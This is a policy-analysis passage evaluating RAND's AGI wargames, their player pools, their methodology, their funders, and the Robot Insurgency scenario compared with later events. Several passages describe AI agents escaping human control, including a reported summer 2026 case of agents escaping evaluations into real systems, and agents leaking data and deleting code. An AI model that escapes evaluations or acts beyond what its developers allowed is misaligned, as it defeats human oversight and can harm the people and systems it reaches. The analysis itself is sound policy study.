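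Officials can look for measures that help with several problems and harm few. A government that understands what the latest models can do can better respond to all five. Frelinger and Mueller want to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country can build much of its resilience alone, and a power grid that can survive a cyberattack does not in itself threaten other countries. It would still worry a rival if the better-protected country seemed to be preparing to attack first and survive the retaliation.

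### Where American and Chinese interests meet

The RAND researchers Chase and Marcellino examined how AGI could lead the United States and China toward both conflict and cooperation. *RAND's Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter that summarizes their paper, reports their view that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. They think this would take careful diplomacy, and they want the two governments to start laying the foundations now.

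The prospects differ considerably among the five problems.

The two countries' interests conflict most sharply over wonder weapons, because each wants one and fears that the other will get one. A promise not to build one would be hard to verify, since the same AI can find flaws for both attackers and defenders. The countries share an interest in keeping AI from making a nuclear first strike look possible, and a narrower agreement to leave each other's nuclear command systems alone would serve both.

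A systemic shift also mainly involves competition, since a gain in one country's military power is usually a loss for the other. But both countries can become richer at once, so competition over economic growth becomes dangerous mostly when a government expects its rival to spend the new wealth on weapons.

The countries' interests are most alike on the problem of nonexperts. A terrorist who made a virus in one country could kill millions in the other, and neither government wants criminals to be able to attack its banks. Each could warn the other about a dangerous group without revealing much about its best AI. Cooperation would be harder if the group had ties to one of the governments, or if a warning would expose a valuable spy.

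Both countries would also suffer if an AI escaped human control, as the players in Robot Insurgency recognized when they wanted China's help. But if preventing an escape means slowing down, each government may want the other to accept the delay, even if both agree that AGI should be safe.

Neither country would benefit from a war that began with a misunderstanding, so both have reasons to reduce instability. But a government may want its rival to be somewhat unsure how it would respond, and a little fear can be useful in a negotiation. That makes it reluctant to share information that would calm a crisis. A channel for communicating about AI incidents would be easier to start with, because the two governments can use it without revealing their most advanced work or agreeing on who should lead.

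### What the list leaves out

Job losses have no clear place among the five problems. They could fit under systemic shifts, because a country that mishandled them might lose tax revenue, social cohesion and eventually military strength. But Mitre's testimony explains systemic shifts almost entirely through military competition. An official who used the testimony as a checklist could cover every item without mentioning workers, even though players raised job losses in nearly every game on economic and social disruption.

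The argument that a national security list shouldn't include every social problem is convincing for ordinary job losses, because the Labor Department already deals with unemployment and the National Security Council has enough to do. It is less convincing if AGI replaces several occupations at once and the unrest limits what a President can do abroad. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes that displacement could escalate into a violent backlash, as happened during some earlier technological revolutions.

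CNAS has its own list of five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control, and downstream political effects. CNAS also calls for programs to soften AGI's impact on society. Unlike RAND's list, its list has no separate category for nonexperts with weapons or for instability, although the paper discusses the risk of war. Officials would do well to use both lists.

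The second omission is public legitimacy, or whether people accept that a government has the right to make a decision and made it properly. Suppose the President orders a military strike because an AI system recommended it, and no official can explain the recommendation. Even if the strike were the right choice, many people would reasonably object that nobody had really decided. If the government loses the public's trust this way, people may ignore its instructions in a later emergency.

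Some experts outside national security put this kind of slow damage first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts from around the world, one expert describes people gradually losing agency and critical judgment as societies hand more decisions to AI. Another prioritizes immediate threats to global security. These are individual opinions, but they show that a list made by defense specialists may leave out what other specialists fear most.

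The most serious omission is a seizure of power at home. In all five problems, the US government is trying to protect the country from a rival, a criminal or an AI. An American leader or company executive with sole control of AGI could also be dangerous. People who try to take power illegally usually need the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that commanded drones and did officials' work might obey whoever controlled them.

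Remedies for the other problems can make this one worse. A secret national program to beat China to AGI would give very few people control of the technology, and shutdown switches built to stop rogue machines could also be used to stop a protest. Congress could require several people from different institutions to approve changes to the most powerful systems, and could give inspectors access to secret projects. These checks would slow development somewhat, but a list meant to show trade-offs should still include them.

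### RAND's later frameworks

RAND's researchers have since looked at AGI in other ways, such as the "AI pentathlon" Jackson describes, which draws on work by Mitre, Predd and Colin Kahl. In it, countries compete to develop AGI, adopt AI across the economy, lead the global market for it, and apply it in the military and intelligence services, while trying to avoid a race to the bottom in safety. The pentathlon covers the economy much more than the five problems do.

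Jackson's main addition is the risk of ordinary accidents. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code, and Jackson expects incidents like these to become a normal part of life. Debates about AGI often concentrate instead on extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or radical abundance. Jackson takes this argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who found that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. People can't foresee every way failures will combine, and they may have too little time to stop one failure from causing the next.

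Many modest accidents could change who wins the race. In an invented example, the leading country gains 100 units a year from AGI and loses 60 to accidents and misuse. A rival starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses only 20 because it manages the risks better. Five years after the leader started, its net gain is 200 and the rival's is 210. This is a better argument for safety than many national security officials usually hear, because it appeals to their desire to win. It works only if the rival survives the first two years as an independent competitor, which someone who expects an early wonder weapon would doubt.

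In March 2026, Predd and colleagues connected these concerns by treating people's control over their own lives and stability between rival powers as parts of one problem. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai translated the report into Chinese. The center's editors were most struck by a passage in which Predd and colleagues find common ground between Washington and Beijing, since neither wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

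That shared interest could support cooperation against an AI that nobody controls. It helps less against a seizure of power at home, because a country can remain independent while its citizens lose any say in how it is run.

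## What the exercises can and cannot show

An official who wants to fund something from RAND's lists, such as a targeted shutdown or a way to trace AI agents, should first find out how much the exercises prove. "Wargame Pathologies", a study that the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council has discussed, names ten elements of a game, including its scenario, rules, players and analysis. A weakness in any of them can make a game fail. RAND publishes enough about its exercises for readers to check several of these elements.

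### Who played

Smith and colleagues give a detailed count of players for the four runs of Robot Insurgency.

| Run | Current or former principals | Other current or former officials | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| **2** | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| **4** | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| **All** | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

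Only six of the 39 players in the first three runs were officials, so those runs are mostly evidence of what AI policy analysts think. Only the fourth resembles a real meeting of officials. The term "principal" may also be loose, because the former officials included deputy secretaries, who normally sit on the committee one level below the one in the exercise. The report's text implies that every group included principals, but the table lists none in run 3.

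All four groups raised some of the same concerns, such as the need to know who was responsible for the attack. These concerns probably don't depend on seniority, because one group consisted of officials and another was made up mainly of junior analysts. Ideas that came from only one or two groups are harder to judge. A single group raised the need for secure communications, and Smith and colleagues don't say which. The idea would deserve more weight if it came from people who had used the government's emergency networks. RAND could label each finding with the run it came from without naming any player.

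Other scenarios had more players. Shenk and colleagues report 119 in the ten runs of Viral Uplift, who were senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. RAND usually has ten to 16 players a session, so the six runs of Two Moonshots would have filled 60 to 96 seats. Shamir and colleagues describe European sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each, or 45 to 60 in all. Those sessions are therefore better evidence than Robot Insurgency of how officials react, although there were only three.

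### Does expertise change the advice?

Experiments with similar games suggest that a player's specialty matters less than one might expect. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer studied how cyber weapons might affect the risk of nuclear war. Their 580 players worked in small groups, each acting as the security cabinet of a fictional country. Each group faced a mild crisis and then a severe one, both written in advance, and no team played the enemy.

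The severity of the crisis affected whether groups put nuclear forces on alert far more than the kind of expert they included. In the mild crisis, 30 percent of the groups with a cyber expert did so, compared with 38 percent of the groups with a nuclear expert. In the severe crisis, the figures were 79 and 81 percent.

Age seemed to matter more, but only in the mild crisis. Two of the 13 groups with an average age in the twenties put nuclear forces on alert, compared with 11 of the 23 groups with an average age of 50 or more. In the severe crisis, most groups in both age ranges chose an alert. Something other than age may explain the gap, since the researchers didn't assign people to groups by age. Still, it is a reason for caution about the first turn of a RAND exercise, when the facts are unclear and junior analysts might recommend something quite different from what former principals would.

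Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the study, said in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'* that cyber and nuclear experts play crises "very similarly" and differ mainly in the details. For example, a cyber specialist might think of calling up the National Guard to help defend the country, an option other players might not know about.

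RAND lists the things players couldn't find, but a group without the right specialist may ask for something the government already has, as players in Robot Insurgency did when they asked for flexible ways to deter China. Before anyone pays for an item on the list, someone who works in that field should check that it doesn't already exist.

Experts can also play badly. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) reports that security experts did no better than other players in a cybersecurity game that a nonprofit ran with many kinds of people. Players tended to ignore information the game gave them and didn't question their earlier decisions. RAND partly guards against this by asking players at the end of turn 2 to reconsider what they recommended in turn 1.

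Nobody has experienced an AGI crisis, so players may not know how little they understand. In *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, Downes-Martin (2009) warns that the least competent quarter of people typically rate themselves above average, while the most competent rate themselves slightly too low. A facilitator therefore shouldn't give a player's view more weight just because the player sounds confident.

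### What a few groups can show

Robot Insurgency had 50 players but only four group discussions. Everyone in a group heard the same arguments, and one persuasive former official could have convinced a dozen other people, so the discussions are much less evidence than 50 separate opinions would be.

A few groups in one place can also be unusual. In the mild crisis that Schneider and colleagues ran, none of the seven groups at Tufts University put nuclear forces on alert, but seven of the 12 groups in Argentina did. Results from either place alone would have been quite misleading about how people respond.

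An issue that comes up in ten runs out of ten is much more likely to be a common concern than one that comes up in four out of four. Suppose that half of all the groups RAND could assemble would raise a certain issue. If RAND picked four groups at random, all four would raise it one time in 16, and if it picked ten, all ten would raise it about one time in 1,000. RAND doesn't choose its groups at random, though, so the real uncertainty is greater.

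The same reasoning applies to what players didn't mention. If one group in five would raise an issue, there is a 41 percent chance that none of four randomly chosen groups would raise it, and an 11 percent chance that none of ten would. An item's absence from the Robot Insurgency list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

These limits are serious for anyone who wants to know how common an opinion is in Washington, but they matter less for RAND's main purpose. A single group can show that a question exists, that reasonable people disagree about it, and what each side argues. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, similarly argues that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how they reach their decisions. Repeating the exercise would not show how likely the crisis is, because RAND decides in advance that it will happen.

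### Whether players know what would change their minds

RAND identifies its key issues mainly from what players said and argued about, but people can be wrong about what would change their advice.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a game that could test this. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which advised the President during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan in 2026. The United States had a new AI weapon, and each team had to recommend rules for using it. The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that the weapon was very accurate and told the others that it was less accurate. They also varied how well its crew was trained.

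Neither the weapon's inaccuracy nor the crew's poor training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, although one would expect both to make teams more careful, and most players would probably say they did. In the second part of the game, the researchers varied whether China wanted to escalate or to keep the status quo, and that did affect the teams' choices.

RAND's published exercises had no comparison groups of this kind. RAND didn't assign its small changes to the scenario at random, so they can't serve as an experiment.

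Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses, a finding that especially needs such a test. Schneider has seen nearly the opposite in games about cyberattacks, where players who aren't sure what happened feel some emotional distance from the attack and less need to respond violently. The 26 deaths in RAND's scenario may explain the difference, but the players may also have been wrong about how uncertainty affects them. RAND could tell some groups that more attacks are certain, tell others that no more are coming, and compare their advice.

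Another useful comparison would be an exercise in which human hackers carry out the same attack without AI. Anything players still asked for would be a general need of cyberdefense. RAND's 1995 exercise on information warfare is a rough version of this, since its players also struggled to identify the attacker. Better ways to identify attackers may be well worth having, but the case for them doesn't depend on AGI.

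Experiments need many groups. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) points out that each extra option or version of a scenario increases the number of players needed. RAND's first 52 runs covered nine scenarios, or fewer than six runs each on average. Splitting six runs between two versions of a scenario would leave only three of each, so one unusual group could hide or create a difference. RAND would learn more about cause and effect by running fewer scenarios many more times, but it would then explore fewer kinds of crisis.

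### What RAND put on the agenda

The first decision listed for players in turn 1 of Robot Insurgency is how to respond when several suspects might be responsible. The first key issue in RAND's report is "Who, exactly, did this?" Players would surely have asked this anyway, but RAND had already prompted them to consider it, so its appearance in all four runs is less significant than it seems. According to RAND's summary of the scenario, the government is already considering a shutdown in turn 1, partly to contain AI agents, which may have given players a strong hint about what they would learn in turn 2.

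Two groups chose to discuss the public's reaction, which wasn't among the listed decisions. Only half as many groups raised this issue, but they did so with less prompting from RAND. Both the number of groups that raised an issue and how much RAND prompted them therefore matter when interpreting the exercises.

RAND also gives participants a menu of courses of action, and Reddie and colleagues leave open whether people who choose from a menu behave like people who can propose anything. A facilitator could test this fairly easily by asking half of the groups for their own ideas before showing them the menu. If these groups rarely suggested a shutdown, RAND would know that its menu had prompted much of the discussion of shutdowns.

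Reddie and colleagues warn that when a game uses real countries, players may act out a caricature of Washington or Beijing based on what they already believed, and pay less attention to the facts of the game. Schneider and colleagues avoided this by inventing countries. RAND could hardly do the same, because it wants to know what real American agencies lack. But when players quickly suspect China, it is hard to tell whether the scenario or the news gave them the idea.

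Reddie and colleagues describe a conflict among making a game easy to analyze, faithful to the real world and engaging to play. RAND's prewritten second turn makes the exercises easier to analyze but somewhat less engaging. Players who know that nothing they recommend will change the next briefing may think less carefully about the risks.

### Who decided what the players meant

RAND analysts who had watched the Robot Insurgency sessions later read through the notes and chose the key issues. Two other RAND researchers reviewed the report. The analysts' presence helps, since notes don't record tone or hesitation well. But people from the organization that wrote the scenario may notice the arguments they expected to hear. As a check, RAND could give the notes to two people who hadn't attended and ask each to choose the key issues independently. If their lists differed greatly, readers would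 know that RAND's list depended heavily on who had made it.

Schneider relies less on what people say at the table. Each group writes down what it is doing, why, by what means and at what risk. Players then answer questions individually, including whether anyone dominated the discussion and whether a different capability would have changed how they played. That last question would suit RAND's exercises well. If most players said that a targeted shutdown would not have changed their advice, that capability would belong lower on the list, even if they had asked for it during the crisis. A five-minute survey would take about 4 percent of a two-hour session.

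Players can also correct a report before it appears. CIGI, the Canadian think tank that held an exercise with the Privy Council Office in 2025, received feedback from participants during and after the event. If RAND shared its notes without the players' names, outside researchers could look for patterns it missed. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* recommends using the records of old games to develop and test theories. RAND would have to remove identifying details carefully, because officials may speak less freely if they expect strangers to read what they said.

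### Who paid

The Robot Insurgency report lists eight donors that made or recommended some of the gifts that funded the research: Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse.

Several of them also fund work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's largest funders. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, helped start two organizations that study threats to human survival, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

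RAND says that it initiated this research itself and that its donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. But donors can affect which subjects researchers study without changing any findings. People who fear that AI will escape human control are more likely to fund a center that studies AGI than one that studies port congestion. RAND emphasized loss of control in Robot Insurgency because of the damage it could cause, which also worries some of RAND's donors.

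A reader can allow for this by separating what RAND assumed, such as the agents' worldwide spread, from what the players worked out, such as how hard it is to mobilize against China while asking for its help. Anyone can check the players' reasoning, and its quality doesn't depend on who paid for the session.

### What other games add

In Intelligence Rising, players find out how their rivals respond. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, in a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. The games lasted almost 200 hours in total, an average of between four and five hours each.

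Teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so no single team won. Stealing an AI model or the secrets behind it was one of the most common moves. Players usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. In RAND's Two Moonshots, players who recommend action against China's program never see a military response.

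These results depend partly on the game's rules, which players have to accept. If the rules make it easy to steal a model or catch up, there will be more thefts and ties. The games are therefore better evidence of how people behave in a close race than of whether the real race will be close.

The record is also less direct than RAND's. The findings come from an independent interviewer's structured discussion with the three senior facilitators, so they rest largely on the facilitators' experience and memory. The game is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as to explore possible futures. The facilitators say they became much more worried about an AI race after running it, which may reflect something important they learned or just repeated exposure to the same frightening story.

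Gruetzemacher and Avin both work with the Cambridge center that Tallinn helped start. So if Intelligence Rising and RAND's exercises lead to the same worry, their agreement confirms it less than agreement between two unconnected groups would.

The facilitators also noticed that American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. RAND largely avoids this problem because no player is the President, and light role-play lets people draw on their own judgment. But RAND's players may consider the President's politics less than real cabinet secretaries have to.

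The full-day Canadian exercise divided people from government, academia and business into breakout groups. They had time to follow an argument much further than RAND's players can, but a single event can't show which concerns would come up again with different people.

| | Who acts for the opponent? | What do researchers mainly use? | What is it best for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day After AGI exercises** | The scenario's writers | Notes on the discussion | Finding questions, disagreements and missing tools |
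| **Intelligence Rising** | Other players | Facilitators' experience | Seeing how rivals respond to one another |
| **Experiments by Schneider and Lamparth** | The scenario's writers | Written responses and surveys | Testing which facts change people's choices |

A government seriously considering sabotage against a Chinese AI program should use more than one of these methods. It could use a Day After exercise to identify the questions, an experiment to learn which facts affect the answers, and a game with a Chinese team to see how the plan might go wrong.

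### The scenario's dates against events

RAND set the crisis in Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026. By December 2026, nothing like it had happened. RAND never offered the scenario as a forecast, and in November 2025 Hodgson and colleagues at RAND wrote that the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled cyberattacks were unknown. But comparing the scenario with events helps show which parts of it are still hypothetical.

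Some parts of the scenarios no longer seem hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped from evaluations and reached real computer systems, as Verma described. The bank JPMorganChase wrote that year that Anthropic's Mythos model could find software vulnerabilities that the most advanced human experts had missed. It added that such abilities could put civilian finance, energy and health systems on the front lines of rivalry between states.

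| In the scenario | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents act outside their developers' control | It has happened, when agents escaped from evaluations |
| AI can find ways into important computer systems | AI can find flaws that leading experts missed |
| Hijacked robots, drones and vehicles kill people across a city | No publicly known case |
| Agents spread around the world and nobody can remove them | No publicly known case |
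| Agents take control of factories | No publicly known case |

The events that would make this a national emergency are all in the last three rows. But RAND could use the real escapes of summer 2026 to write a less extreme second turn, in which agents are on only a few known computers.

RAND's assumption that technology would not change much in the meantime has held up less well than its fictional attack. Players in spring 2025 had to judge what attackers could do and how quickly investigators could respond. Both judgments could change with AI that finds flaws faster than experts do, because attackers can exploit the flaws and defenders can repair them. A group that plays the scenario now may give different advice even if its members are as cautious as the earlier players.

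In August 2026, CNAS still described AGI as something that could emerge in the near to medium term. If a company announced AGI today, the dispute at the center of Two Moonshots would probably start again, with people arguing over definitions and proof as RAND's players did in 2025.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the danger. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency is 5 percent a year, and another thinks it is 0.5 percent. If a year passes without an attack, neither has much reason to change their mind, because the first thought that outcome was 95 percent likely and the second thought it was 99.5 percent likely.
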